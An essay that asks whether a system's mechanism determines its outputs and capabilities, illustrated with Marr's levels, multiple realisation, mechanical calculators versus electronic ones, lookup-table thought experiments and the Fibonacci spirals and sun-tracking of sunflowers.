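# Whether a System's Mechanism Determines What It Can Do

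## What the inference claims

An argument from mechanism is an inference from how a system works to what it can or cannot do. A system's mechanism is its parts, their arrangement and their interactions; its output is what it produces for a given input. People make such arguments about locks, pumps, brains and computers. Philosophers and scientists have disagreed for decades over which of the arguments about brains and computers are sound.

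People sometimes infer what a thing can do from how it is made. A locksmith promises that a copied key will open the front door because its cuts match those of the old key, and is nearly always right. A customer at a flea market opens the back of a watch, finds no battery and concludes that it cannot keep time. This conclusion is wrong because the watch runs on a coiled spring.

### Four inferences

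At least four different inferences pass for "arguing from the mechanism", and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

- Same mechanism, so same output: two systems work in the same way, and one of them gives a certain output for a certain input, so the other gives it too. This is the locksmith's reasoning.
- Different mechanism, so different output: two systems work in different ways, and one of them does a certain thing, so the other does not. The customer knew battery watches and saw that this one was different.
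- This mechanism, so these limits: a system works in a certain way, and nothing that works in that way can do a certain thing, so this system cannot do it.
- Same output, so same mechanism: two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, so they work in the same way.

The customer's conclusion does not follow from the locksmith's. A key with the same cuts will open the door, but so will a crowbar, which has no cuts. The customer's reasoning may be tempting because it looks like the locksmith's with a "not" added to each side.

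As universal claims, the customer's inference and the inference from same output to same mechanism are logically equivalent. If different mechanisms always gave different outputs, two systems with the same outputs could never have different mechanisms. A single pair of systems that differ inside but do the same thing is therefore enough to refute both claims. A spring watch and a battery watch are such a pair, if we ignore differences of a fraction of a second.

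The inference to limits is logically stronger because its conclusion follows from its premises. It also needs no second system for comparison. The only difficulty is the middle premise, "nothing that works in that way can do it", which covers every possible system of the kind, not just the familiar ones. Read charitably, the flea-market customer relied on a similar premise, "nothing without a battery can keep time", which was false. I suspect that many bad arguments from mechanism arise in the same way, when someone notices a difference from a known system and then treats it as a limit.

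### Complete and partial descriptions

There is a sense in which mechanism plainly does determine output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* (2003) defines determinism, roughly, as the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate every event. For a deterministic system that moves in steps, two rules are enough to spell this out. Write s for the system's state, x for its input and y for its output at step t:

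s(t+1) = F(s(t), x(t))

y(t) = G(s(t), x(t))

The rule F gives the next state and the rule G gives the output. Anyone who has both rules, the starting state and the inputs can work out the first output and the second state, then the second output and the third state, and so on for as long as the system runs. Two systems that share all of this must produce the same outputs. The starting state has to match too, since two watches of the same model set an hour apart will keep showing different times.

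If a mechanism involves chance, the result changes only a little, since a complete description still fixes the probability of each output, but not which output occurs. In *The nature of mental states*, the philosopher Hilary Putnam (1975) used a table to describe organisms. For every combination of state and sensory input, the table lists the probability of each next state and each movement. A deterministic machine is the special case in which every probability is 0 or 1.

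Nobody should disagree so far, but hardly anyone who argues from mechanism knows F, G and the starting state. They have a phrase, such as "it is made of gears" or "it multiplies matrices", that fits a great many systems. Gears turn the hands of a clock, the drum of a music box and the blades of a food mixer.

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the simplest kind is a single row. Multiplying the pair (3, 5) by the row (1, 1) means computing 1×3 + 1×5, which gives the sum, 8. The row (1, −1) gives the difference, −2, and the row (0, 1) gives the second number, 5. Systems that use these three rows all multiply matrices by the same procedure, but they compute different functions because their rows contain different numbers, which the phrase "multiplies matrices" leaves out.

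A partial description of a system can still support a conclusion, but only if the conclusion holds for every system that fits the description. For example, a car's mechanical mileage counter with five wheels, each with ten digits, has 10⁵ = 100,000 possible readings, so it shows the same reading at 100,000 miles as at zero. This is true whatever the wheels are made of and however they are driven. Gualtiero Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, draws similar boundaries between whole classes of computing device. A logic gate performs only trivial operations on pairs of bits, while an ordinary digital computer can compute any computable function until it runs out of memory or time. For Piccinini, a mechanistic explanation shows that a system has its capacities because of its components, their functions and their organisation. "It is made of gears" partly describes the components, but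 not their functions or organisation.

A single system can also satisfy many true descriptions at once, as Putnam pointed out. A computer may be multiplying matrices and forecasting rain, and the two descriptions are compatible. The word "only" in "it only multiplies matrices" therefore adds the claim that no more interesting description is also true, and the fact that the system multiplies matrices doesn't support that claim.

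Many descriptions can be true of one machine, but it doesn't follow that every description is. Putnam, in later work, and the philosopher John Searle argued that any physical system performs any computation if we can freely choose how to match physical states to computational ones. In that case, saying what a system computes would tell us nothing about it. Piccinini argues that the choice cannot be free, because engineers and neuroscientists settle which computation a device or a brain performs by evidence about its parts and what they do. This seems right to me, at least as an account of how the sciences proceed.

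### Marr's three levels

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr sorted these descriptions into three levels: the task a system performs, the algorithm (step-by-step procedure) it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. He argued that nobody could understand flight by studying only feathers, because we need aerodynamics to make sense of the feathers, and he wanted to explain perception in the same way.

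Marr illustrated these with a supermarket cash register. Its task is addition, which maps a pair of numbers, such as 3 and 4, to a single number, 7. A full account of the task also has to explain why the machine adds rather than, say, multiplies. Marr's explanation was that addition fits rules any shopper would accept: buying nothing costs nothing, neither the order of the goods nor paying for them in two piles changes the total, and returning an item for a refund cancels its price. He held that these rules define addition.

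Marr's four rules do not quite determine what a cash register charges. A register could cube each price, add the cubes and take the cube root of the result. It would obey all four rules, yet charge about 4.50 for two items priced at 3 and 4. Adding a rule that an extra one-dollar item always raises the bill by one dollar is enough to fix the totals for whole-dollar prices. The error does not undermine Marr's scheme, but it shows that a description of the task can be incomplete too.

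At the level of the algorithm, the designer chooses a way of writing numbers and a procedure that works on them. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. The choice affects which tasks are easy. Powers of ten are easy to spot in Arabic numerals and powers of two in binary, while multiplication is difficult in Roman numerals. The usual procedure for addition starts with the rightmost digits and carries when a sum exceeds 9. A child with a pencil and the transistors in the cash register may both follow this procedure, though their physical implementations are very different. Marr also gives the example of a computer that W. D. Hillis and B. Silverman made from Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which runs a standard algorithm for never losing at tic-tac-toe.

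Marr (1976) had listed four levels rather than three in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, separating the particular mechanisms from the hardware. The number of levels matters less here than how loosely they constrain each other, since a fact about one level often leaves the others open.

A popular objection in Marr's day was that brains work in parallel and computers serially, so a computer could not perform the tasks that a brain performs. Marr replied that serial and parallel are different kinds of algorithm, and that one can rewrite anything programmed in parallel as a serial program. This answers the objection if it is about which functions a computer can compute. It is a weaker answer if the objection is about speed, because the serial version may take far longer, and an animal that recognises a tiger too late to escape has not performed the same task in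 any useful sense. Marr also noted that some algorithms suit some materials better than others. The physical level therefore still affects which algorithms are practical. Nerve fibres grow individually and in three dimensions, so a brain can easily form many connections, and these outnumber its cells by a factor of about ten thousand. In the computers of Marr's time, wiring was mostly confined to two dimensions, and serial methods often worked better.

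### Multiple realisation and the grain of description

In philosophy, multiple realisation means that different mechanisms produce the same function or state. Putnam used the idea against the theory that every kind of mental state is identical to some physical-chemical state of the brain. If that theory is true, and both a mammal and an octopus can be hungry, then the same physical-chemical state must underlie hunger in both. A single psychological state that they share, but that has a different physical basis in each, would refute the theory. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that there is such a state, though he had not established it. He conceded that the eyes of octopuses and mammals had evolved from different kinds of cells into nearly identical structures, and that their brain states might conceivably have converged in the same way.

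Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the point beyond minds. Economists generalise about monetary exchange, which people can carry out by handing over strings of wampum (shell beads), handing over dollar bills or signing cheques. These events have almost nothing physical in common, but that does not matter to the economist. Fodor added, following Putnam, that if automata can share an organism's psychology at all, one could probably make them "out of practically anything".

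Putnam and Fodor wanted to show that psychology does not reduce to brain science or physics. Judging an argument from mechanism does not require settling whether they succeeded. Different mechanisms can perform the same function, which is enough to show that a difference in mechanism does not establish a difference in output.

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale questioned how common real examples are. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), they argued that philosophers describe mental states coarsely, so that human hunger and octopus hunger count as the same state, but describe brains finely, so that any difference in tissue counts as a different state. Most of the mismatch disappears when both are described at the same level of detail. Brains are also alike across species when described coarsely. The anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, for example, compared 55 species and gave matching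 numbers to areas he took to correspond. Human and octopus hunger also differ when described finely, since an octopus and a person look for different food in different ways.

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro turned this sort of doubt into a test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* sets out. Shapiro had earlier argued that a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design are not two ways of pulling a cork, because the metal makes no difference to the pulling. For true multiple realisation, Polger and Shapiro require two systems to perform relevantly the same function in relevantly different ways, and the internal differences must contribute to the sameness of the function. They call systems that pass "differently the same", and argue that most of the well-known candidates fail because they are only differently different.

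Experimenters redirected ferrets' visual nerve fibres early in development, so that signals from the eyes reached the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. The ferrets could still see to some extent. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that sceptics object to treating this as vision by a different mechanism, because the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and their auditory cortex had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. So the function was not quite the same as normal vision, and the mechanism was not quite as different as it had seemed.

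Defenders of multiple realisation have answers. Ken Aizawa points to compensating differences, where a change in one part offsets a change in another and the overall property stays exactly the same. Mazviita Chirimuuta objects that the test would probably exclude many cases of biological robustness, where a living system keeps functioning despite underlying changes, even though biologists care about these cases. It is also unclear what "the same grain" means when comparing behaviour with tissue, since no common scale measures both.

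I think that the critics are right about many of the examples, but that this does little to support the flea-market customer's inference. It fails if there is even one good counterexample, and Polger and Shapiro accept some, among them the camera eye and the compound eye. Their criticism does change the standard for calling two mechanisms different. Any two systems differ if examined closely enough, both in what they are made of and in what they do, if only by a few milliseconds. Someone who argues from a difference therefore has to say which difference it is and why it should affect the output in question.

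The inference from same output to same mechanism is also weaker, though not worthless. Putnam holds that similar behaviour is some reason to suspect a similar functional organisation and a much weaker reason to suspect similar physical details. Polger and Shapiro are stricter about the inference to function. They hold that the same behaviour in the same circumstances does not establish even that the same psychological function produced it.

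### Output, capability and understanding

A capability is the range of inputs for which a system gives the right output within stated limits of time and memory. For a watch, the inputs are all the moments at which somebody might look at it. A stopped watch shows the right time only twice a day, so it does not have the capability to tell the time.

A single right answer is weak evidence that a system has a capability, since luck or a stored answer could produce it. A single wrong answer is also weak evidence that the system lacks the capability, since it may be what Piccinini calls a "miscomputation", where a device is computing a certain function but outputs the wrong value. Such an error differs from a limit of the design. A mechanic can fix a five-wheel mileage counter that jams at 40,000 miles, but no repair will let those five wheels show 100,000.

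"Cannot" is ambiguous for the same reason. It may mean that a system fails on every input, that it fails on some inputs, or that it fails on inputs above a certain size in the time allowed. Even the digital computer, with its very wide range, cannot do sums too long for its memory. An argument that a system fails on some inputs does not show that it fails on all of them, so I would want to know which inputs a claim of this form covers before agreeing or disagreeing with it.

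Capability is also different from understanding or consciousness. *The algorithm isn't doing X, it's just doing Y* explains that computer scientists say an algorithm does a task if someone could accomplish the task by using it. A phone finds the shortest way to the pub in this sense, because a person can get the route from the coloured pixels on its screen. A machine can meet this standard without thinking. Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM reductionism*, similarly discusses what AI systems are capable of and sets aside whether they are conscious.

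Whether a machine understands its answers is a separate question from whether they are right. Even if a route-finder understands nothing about roads, that alone is no reason to expect it to give wrong directions. To expect that, one must also assume that nothing without understanding could give right answers over such a wide range. This assumption is itself a claim about limits, and it needs its own support.

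## The calculator and the arithmometer

Arithmetic is a convenient test for these inferences because nobody disputes the right answers. In 1820 Charles Xavier Thomas de Colmar patented the arithmometer, a calculating machine with brass gears and a hand crank. An electronic calculator has neither, but both machines give 170,664 when multiplying 547 by 312.

### How the arithmometer multiplies

*Making the arithmometer count* (Johnston, 1997) describes the arithmometer's two main parts. The user sets a number on a row of sliders on a fixed plate, and a row of dials on a movable carriage shows the result. Under each slider is a metal cylinder with nine teeth of different lengths, a design that goes back to Leibniz. The slider moves a small gear along the cylinder. When the slider is at 1, only the longest tooth reaches the gear, and when it is at 7, seven teeth do. One turn of the crank then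 turns the cylinder once and moves the gear by seven teeth. A pair of bevel gears passes this movement up to a dial, which advances by seven digits.

Adding 7 moves a dial from 0 to 7, but a dial at 5 passes 9 and stops at 2, so the next dial to the left has to move on by one. In the Archimedes, a later machine of the same type, a finger on the dial's axle pushes a lever whenever the dial goes from 9 to 0. The lever slides a single extra tooth into place in the next column, and that tooth pushes the next dial on by one.

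F. J. W. Whipple, in *Calculating Machines* (1914), called the carry the most delicate part of a calculating machine. The gears can add all the columns at once, which a person cannot do, but the carries have to run from right to left. Adding 57,447 and 21,586 column by column gives 78,923, with one carry waiting for the 2 and another for the 9. A third carry, for the 8, appears only when the 9 turns over to 0, and the answer becomes 79,033. Whipple also wrote that no machine he knew of "can be said to know the addition table". To add 3 to 5, a machine adds 1 three times in quick succession.

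Multiplication is repeated addition, but 547 × 312 does not take 312 turns. Moving the carriage one place makes each turn count ten times as much. Paul Breedveld, in *Rise & Fall of the Mechanical Calculator*, works through this product with 547 on the sliders:

| Turn | Carriage position | Amount added | Dials show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | units | 547 | 547 |
| 2 | units | 547 | 1,094 |
| 3 | tens | 5,470 | 6,564 |
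| 4 | hundreds | 54,700 | 61,264 |
| 5 | hundreds | 54,700 | 115,964 |
| 6 | hundreds | 54,700 | 170,664 |

The number of turns is the sum of the multiplier's digits, 3 + 1 + 2 = 6. An operator who set 312 on the sliders and multiplied by 547 would get the same product, but only after 5 + 4 + 7 = 16 turns.

Strictly speaking, the machine multiplies only with its operator's help, because the operator counts the turns and moves the carriage. Gears can do this work too. Thomas's machines of the 1820s had an extra slider for the multiplier and made the right number of rotations by themselves. The Swiss MADAS of 1936, which also used stepped cylinders, multiplied and divided automatically.

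### The same product in binary

An electronic circuit can reach 170,664 by another route. In binary each digit is 0 or 1, and each place is worth twice the place to its right. The number 312 is 100111000, because 312 = 256 + 32 + 16 + 8. Shifting a binary number one place to the left doubles it, just as writing a zero after a decimal number multiplies it by ten. The circuit goes through the multiplier's digits from right to left, adding a shifted copy of 547 for every 1 and nothing for every 0:

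547 × 8 = 4,376

547 × 16 = 8,752

547 × 32 = 17,504

547 × 256 = 140,032

The running totals are 4,376, 13,128, 30,632 and 170,664. Only the last also appears among the arithmometer's totals. The circuit also works differently within each column. Instead of counting teeth, it uses just four facts about single digits, the most complicated of which is that 1 + 1 gives 0 and a carry.

The two procedures look much more alike when described more coarsely. Both split the multiplier by place value and add up shifted copies of the other number. Whether they are "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed the description is. Bechtel and Mundale made the same point about hunger.

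Many pocket calculators use some form of decimal arithmetic instead of pure binary. The programming magazine Dr. Dobb's states that all of them do, because binary fractions can only approximate common decimals such as 0.1. The usual scheme is binary-coded decimal, which writes each decimal digit separately in four binary digits. In an example from *Integers*, a University of Maryland lecture page, 1739 becomes 0001 0111 0011 1001. According to William Egbert's *Personal Calculator Algorithms I*, Hewlett-Packard's personal calculators used binary-coded decimal processors from the HP-35 onwards.

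The chip in the Sinclair Scientific, a pocket calculator from 1974, had no circuit for multiplying. Ken Shirriff, in *Reversing Sinclair's amazing 1974 calculator hack*, explains that its program adds the first number as many times as the last digit of the multiplier, then multiplies the first number by ten and moves to the next digit. For 547 × 312, it adds 547 twice, 5,470 once and 54,700 three times. The Sinclair therefore uses almost the same algorithm as a nineteenth-century brass arithmometer, and a different one from a binary multiplication circuit, even though that circuit is also made of silicon.

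### Where the mechanism reaches the output

The calculator and the arithmometer give the same answer to 547 × 312, but not to every problem. Thomas sold one model with five sliders and ten dials and another with eight sliders and sixteen dials, like the one in Harvard's Collection of Historical Scientific Instruments. Sixteen dials can show the product of any two eight-digit numbers, since the largest such product, 9,999,999,800,000,001, has sixteen digits.

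When a result is too long for the register, the carry from the leftmost dial is lost, and the register starts again from zero like a mileage counter. A register of ten dials loses every multiple of 10^10, while a register of 32 binary digits loses every multiple of 2^32, or 4,294,967,296. If both add 3,000,000,000 and 2,000,000,000, the dials show 5,000,000,000 and the binary register holds 705,032,704. Anyone who knew the two mechanisms could tell from these answers which machine produced each one.

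Some of the machines Whipple describes have no separate mechanism for subtraction, so operators use the lost carry to subtract. To subtract 644 from 5,000 on six dials, the operator adds 999,356 to 5,000. The full sum is 1,004,356, but the leading 1 drops off and leaves 4,356, the right answer.

These machines divide by repeated subtraction, and the same effect shows when the operator has subtracted once too often. Breedveld divides 3,936 by 123 and subtracts 1,230 from a remainder of only 246. Nine dials would then show 999,999,016. (Breedveld's slides have 999990166, apparently a slip.) An operator who sees the row of nines adds 1,230 back and moves the carriage.

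Speed also depends on the mechanism. Breedveld gives about 450 additions a minute for the MADAS and about 1,200 for the American Marchant Silent Speed, whose gears ran continuously instead of starting and stopping. The arithmometer's sliders, however, were slow to set. The historian Michael R. Williams, quoted by the Early Office Museum, thought such machines better suited to many operations on a few numbers than to long columns of figures. An accountant might therefore have found the arithmometer slower than an astronomer did.

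Parts also wore out. The Prudential, a British insurer, used 24 arithmometers for its 1877 valuation, and in one month of that year 12 machines needed repairs. Johnston reports that the company checked one machine's results on another to guard against errors. The engineer Henry Brunel traced one set of wrong answers to a worn carry mechanism that failed only when the carriage was in a particular position. Thomas redesigned the carry mechanism more often than any other part, and used at least five versions up to the 1860s.

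We can predict what such an error will look like from a description of the mechanism alone. Suppose that, on the second turn in the table above, the units dial passes 9 but the tens dial does not move on. The dials show 1,084 instead of 1,094, and if nothing else goes wrong, the final answer is 170,654, which is 10 too low. A single lost carry always makes the sum too low by a power of ten on a decimal machine and by a power of two on a binary one.

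Errors can come from the algorithm rather than the material. The Sinclair Scientific calculates pi as 4 × arctan 1 and gives 3.1440, where the correct value is 3.1416. Hackaday's *your own sinclair scientific calculator* (2018) describes a replica that runs the original 320-instruction program on an Arduino, a modern circuit board, and also gives 3.1440.

### Why both machines add

Let r(n) be the physical state that stands for the number n. In the arithmometer this is a set of dial positions, and in a circuit it is a pattern of voltages. Let ⊕ be what the machine does with two such states. For all numbers a and b whose sum fits in the register, a working machine satisfies

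r(a) ⊕ r(b) = r(a + b)

In this sense both machines preserve the structure of addition, although r and ⊕ stand for quite different things in each. The numerals on the dials fix r before the crank turns, so nobody can choose r afterwards to make the equation hold.

But a complete list of answers would also satisfy the equation, and many people would hesitate to say that someone who looks up an answer is adding. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque tried to explain the difference. He was replying to Searle, who had imagined a man answering messages in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding a word. Levesque replaced the Chinese with arithmetic. A person who cannot add sits in a room with a book, receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and has to return their sums.

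Book A contains the sum of every possible list. It has 10^200 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe, so it cannot exist. Book B is a pamphlet with a 10 × 10 table of single-digit sums and instructions for working through the columns from right to left with carries. Levesque holds that a person who memorises Book B has learned to add, perhaps without realising that the marks stand for numbers.

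Levesque does not object to tables as such. A book with a 100 × 100 table of two-digit sums would still teach addition, but in base 100. For Levesque, a procedure adds if it takes the numbers apart, adds the pieces and puts the results together, so that it extends to longer numbers with hardly any change. By this standard the arithmometer adds, since a bigger one just has more columns. For the Paris exhibition of 1855, Thomas had one built that was about six feet long, with 15 sliders and 30 dials.

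Levesque goes a little too far in calling this the only alternative to looking up the answer. Tom Osborne, a technical adviser at Hewlett-Packard, described another in an article on the website Vcalc. Each number goes in a counter, and one counter counts down to zero while the other counts up. This method works for numbers of any length without adding column by column. It is still addition by any ordinary standard, so the example does little to weaken Levesque's main point.

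### "Artificial Addition"

In *Artificial Addition* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines a world in which people evolved the ability to add sheep but have no idea how they do it. Their calculators store facts that experts have typed in, such as that twenty-one plus sixteen equals thirty-seven, for numbers up to one hundred. Entering two hundred plus two hundred produces the message "Error: Outrange". The calculators store each number as a label with no digits inside it, so they can't add digit by digit and carry.

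The people in the story notice that the machines fail on large numbers and argue about what is missing. Some want to give the machines more facts, or to build one that can learn them by observing apples or reading the Web. Others want to copy evolution or to scan a human brain neuron by neuron. One thinks that calculators need as much computing power as a brain, and expects them to have it between 4:00 and 4:30 in the morning on 27 April 2031. Another cites a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel about the limits of formal systems, and concludes that the brain must use quantum physics to add. A follower of Searle objects that no machine could really add, because it would contain only labels for numbers.

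Several of these are arguments from mechanism. The critics are right that the calculators in the story cannot add two hundred and two hundred. The calculators fail because their algorithm stores whole sums, not because they lack brain-like parts or experience, as the critics claim. An arithmometer has no brain-like parts and no experience of apples, but it adds two hundred and two hundred in two turns of the crank.

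Yudkowsky concludes that it is dangerous to believe claims you could not work out for yourself, and that people invent clever ways around gaps in their understanding when they should fill them. He adds that until you know your idea will work, it won't. This looks too strong, because evolution gave the people in the story the ability to add without anyone having to understand addition. He also makes fun of the hope that neural networks could learn arithmetic their makers do not understand, but training has since produced networks that add by procedures nobody wrote into them.

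The parable works better as a warning that people who do not know how a task can be done are badly placed to say which feature of a machine prevents it. But Yudkowsky chose addition, for which readers already know a short procedure, and that example cannot show that every task has one. He also cites a real case, in which researchers devised dozens of special logics for everyday reasoning. For instance, an alarm suggests a burglar until one hears of a small earthquake nearby. Judea Pearl's probabilistic networks then handled such reasoning compactly.

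### What a table costs

Adding more facts would not have helped the story's engineers much. A team of experts could type in a table of every sum of two whole numbers from 0 to 100, which has 101 × 101 = 10,201 entries. But there are 10^8 eight-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros, and so 10^16 ordered pairs of them. One expert typing an entry every second, day and night, would need about 317 million years. Entering each pair in only one order would cut that time nearly in half.

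An arithmometer for the same sums needs eight cylinders, eight sliding gears, nine dials and carry mechanisms. Each extra digit adds one column to the machine but makes the table a hundred times larger.

Between the full table and the simplest procedure lie many compromises. Levesque's two-digit columns are one of them. In general, a method that adds k decimal digits at a time needs a table of 10^(2k) sums, and it works through two eight-digit numbers in 8/k steps. In the following comparison a step is one count or one column, including its carry:

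| Method | Sums stored | Steps for two eight-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Osborne's counters | 0 | up to 99,999,999 |
| Binary columns | 4 | 27 |
| Decimal columns | 100 | 8 |
| Two-digit columns | 10,000 | 4 |
| Four-digit columns | 100,000,000 | 2 |
| Complete table | 10^16 | 1 |

All six methods compute the same function, and a machine's material does not determine which one it uses, since brass can hold a table too. Whipple describes a machine called the Millionaire that had the multiplication table built into it as pairs of metal tongues, whose lengths gave the two digits of each product. It multiplied by 7 in one turn of the handle, while an arithmometer needs seven. For 547 × 312 it would take three turns instead of six.

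Multiplication has cheaper procedures as well. The school method for two n-digit numbers multiplies every digit of one by every digit of the other, which takes n² small multiplications. Levesque mentions a method that Karatsuba and Ofman published in 1962, which splits each number into two halves. If the halves are a and b in one number and c and d in the other, the school method needs the four products ac, ad, bc and bd. But only the sum of ad and bc matters, and

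ad + bc = (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd

so three multiplications are enough. Repeating the trick on the halves, and on their halves, reduces the count for 1,024-digit numbers from 1,048,576 to about 59,000, at the price of some extra additions.

Requirements like these also matter for a well-known thought experiment in which a program passes for a human in conversation by looking up every reply in a giant table. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, insists that such a table must be exhaustive, not a vaguely imagined collection of tricks. An exhaustive table soon becomes too large for any possible memory. In 2009 Levesque put the practical limit of storage at around 10^20 numbers, only enough to hold the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Better hardware has raised that limit and will raise it again, but adding one digit to each number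 in the pair takes a hundred times as much storage.

An argument from mechanism can therefore succeed by showing that a task would take too much time or storage. A machine that stores every sum separately cannot add twenty-digit numbers, because its table would need 10^40 entries. Being made of brass does not justify the same conclusion. The material affects how long each step takes and how much a given volume can store, while the algorithm determines how many steps and entries a problem needs. For large inputs, the algorithm usually matters more. Osborne's counters, running electronically at a million counts a second, could take almost 32 years to add two fifteen-digit numbers, while the brass machine that Thomas exhibited in 1855 could add them in two turns of the crank.

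## The sunflower

A calculator and an arithmometer give the same answer to every sum that fits both their registers. A sunflower has much less in common with a calculating device, but its seed head usually shows numbers from the Fibonacci sequence, which an arithmometer can also produce. The young plant turns to follow the sun, as a motorised solar panel does.

### Spirals in the seed head

The Fibonacci sequence runs 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34, 55, 89 and so on. From the third number onwards, each is the sum of the two before it. An operator can generate the sequence on an arithmometer by adding 21 to 34, then 34 to 55, and so on until the sums have too many digits for the machine. The seeds on a sunflower head line up in two sets of spirals, one clockwise and one anticlockwise. The numbers of spirals in the two sets are usually neighbours in the sequence, such as 34 and 55.

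The sunflower produces 55 spirals without adding 21 to 34. Douady and Couder (1996), in *Phyllotaxis as a Dynamical Self Organizing Process*, start from a growth rule that the botanist Wilhelm Hofmeister proposed in 1868. New buds form one at a time, at regular intervals, on the edge of a small round region at the tip of the shoot. Each bud forms where the earlier ones leave the most room. As the shoot grows, the buds move straight outwards and make space for new ones.

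If the buds move away quickly, only the latest one is still close when the next one forms, so the largest gap is directly opposite it, at 180°. If they move more slowly, the last two buds are both still near the edge, on opposite sides, so the next bud forms to the left or right of the line between them. This first sideways step sets the direction of turning for all later buds. The more earlier buds remain nearby, the closer the angle between successive buds gets to 137.5°. The exact value is 360° × (2 − φ), where φ = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 is the golden ratio. The ratio of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers approaches φ as the numbers grow.

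Some arithmetic connects the angle with the spirals. Taking the angle as 137.508°:

21 × 137.508° = 8 full turns + 7.7°

34 × 137.508° = 13 full turns − 4.7°

55 × 137.508° = 21 full turns + 2.9°

Bud 35 therefore lies in almost the same direction as bud 1, only 4.7° to one side. Joining buds 1, 35, 69 and so on makes a gentle spiral, and there are 34 of these spirals because buds 2 to 34 each begin another. Joining every 55th bud makes 55 spirals that wind the other way, because bud 56 lies slightly to the other side of bud 1. Which set stands out depends on how tightly the buds are packed.

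### Magnetic drops in a dish

Nothing in Hofmeister's rule is specific to plants. Douady and Couder tested whether the rule was enough by itself in an experiment first published in 1992. They filled an 8-centimetre-wide Teflon dish with silicone oil and placed it in a magnetic field that was weakest in the middle. Drops of magnetic liquid fell into the centre at regular intervals. Each drop became a small magnet that drifted towards the rim and repelled the others. The drift stood in for growth, and the repulsion pushed each new drop into the largest gap.

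When the drops fell slowly, each one moved off in the opposite direction to the last. At a faster rate the angle between successive drops fell to 150°, and at a still faster rate it fell to 139°, with 5 spirals one way and 8 the other, well short of 34 and 55. For the larger numbers, Douady and Couder rely on a numerical simulation and an argument about how a plant develops. As it does, each bud moves a shorter distance outwards, relative to the size of the growing tip, before the next one forms, and the numbers of spirals increase step by step through the Fibonacci sequence.

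That relative distance is the only quantity that matters in their model. Let V be the speed at which a bud or drop moves outwards, T the time between one and the next, and R the radius of the central region. The pattern depends on

G = V × T / R

In the dish, a speed of 1 centimetre per second, an interval of 1 second and a radius of 1 centimetre give G = 1. Typical values in a shoot are a thousandth of a micrometre per second, 100,000 seconds (a little over a day) and 100 micrometres, which also give G = 1. The drop moves ten million times as fast as the bud, but the arrangement is the same.

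The spirals are therefore weak evidence of what keeps the buds apart. The Max Planck Institute for Biology's *Phyllotaxis* describes the classical explanation, in which existing leaves inhibit new ones nearby. Douady and Couder point out that pressure between buds, or a buckling surface, would have the same effect.

### Counting real sunflowers

Real seed heads are less regular than those in the model. *Novel Fibonacci and non-Fibonacci structure in the sunflower* (Swinton and Ochu, 2016) reports data on 657 sunflowers that members of the public grew for a museum project in Manchester. Swinton and Ochu obtained 768 spiral counts from the photographs, because one head could supply a clockwise count, an anticlockwise count or both. Of these, 565 (74 per cent) were Fibonacci numbers. Another 67 belonged to related series, mostly the Lucas numbers (1, 3, 4, 7, 11, 18, 29, 47, 76), which follow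 the same adding rule from different starting numbers. The remaining 136 (about 18 per cent) were neither.

Two earlier surveys, covering 459 heads in total, had reported no exceptions, but with no explanation of how their authors counted. Counting spirals takes judgement, and the growers and the photograph reviewer disagreed on 266 of the 745 counts they both made. Among the clearest patterns, only a small percentage of counts fell outside the Fibonacci and related series, so poor photographs and untidy heads may explain some of the 136, but not all of them. One head had 50 spirals one way and 48 the other, and another clearly had 62.

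Swinton and Ochu found that many of the exceptions differed from a Fibonacci number by one, with 49 counts one below and 17 one above. The number 54, one below 55, was by itself more common than 47, the most common Lucas number. A lost carry in an adding machine never changes a sum by exactly one, so a sunflower with 54 spirals does not show that kind of error.

Small spiral counts are weaker evidence of a Fibonacci pattern than large ones. Swinton and Ochu repeat a warning that Fibonacci numbers and three related series include all but three of the first 17 whole numbers, so almost any small count will fit one of them. The 5 and 8 spirals in the dish of oil would be weak evidence if Douady and Couder had not also measured the angle. The rule for spirals also does not apply as well to petals. Neumann (2026), in *Variations in ray flower numbers of Common Daisy (Bellis perennis L.)*, counted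 the ray flowers, which look like petals, on 563 daisies. The most common number was 42 and the median was 46, neither of which is a Fibonacci number.

### How a young sunflower follows the sun

A young sunflower turns from east to west during the day and swings back at night. It lacks the motor organs that turn some other sun-following plants. Atamian, Creux and colleagues found that it moves by uneven growth (*Circadian regulation of sunflower heliotropism, floral orientation, and pollinator visits*, 2016). The east side of the stem grows faster during the day, which tips the top west, and the west side grows faster at night, which tips it back.

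Researchers tested the link between stem growth and sun-following in dwarf sunflowers that lack the growth hormone gibberellin. These plants had very short stems and did not visibly follow the sun. A dose of the hormone restored both growth and movement for a while, and then the two declined together. Older plants stop following the sun as their stems stop growing, and end up facing east.

A plant that only bent towards the light would stay facing west after sunset. Atamian and colleagues showed that the sunflower's turn back to the east at night depends on its circadian clock, a chemical cycle inside its cells that lasts about a day. They moved plants from a field into a chamber with a fixed lamp overhead, and the plants kept swinging east and west for several days, though less and less. In another test, four lamps came on one after another to imitate the sun's path. On a 24-hour cycle,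 the plants began to turn back east as soon as the lights went off. On a 30-hour cycle, they no longer reached their furthest point west when the lights went off, and their movements at night became erratic. The regular pattern returned when the plants went back to a 24-hour cycle.

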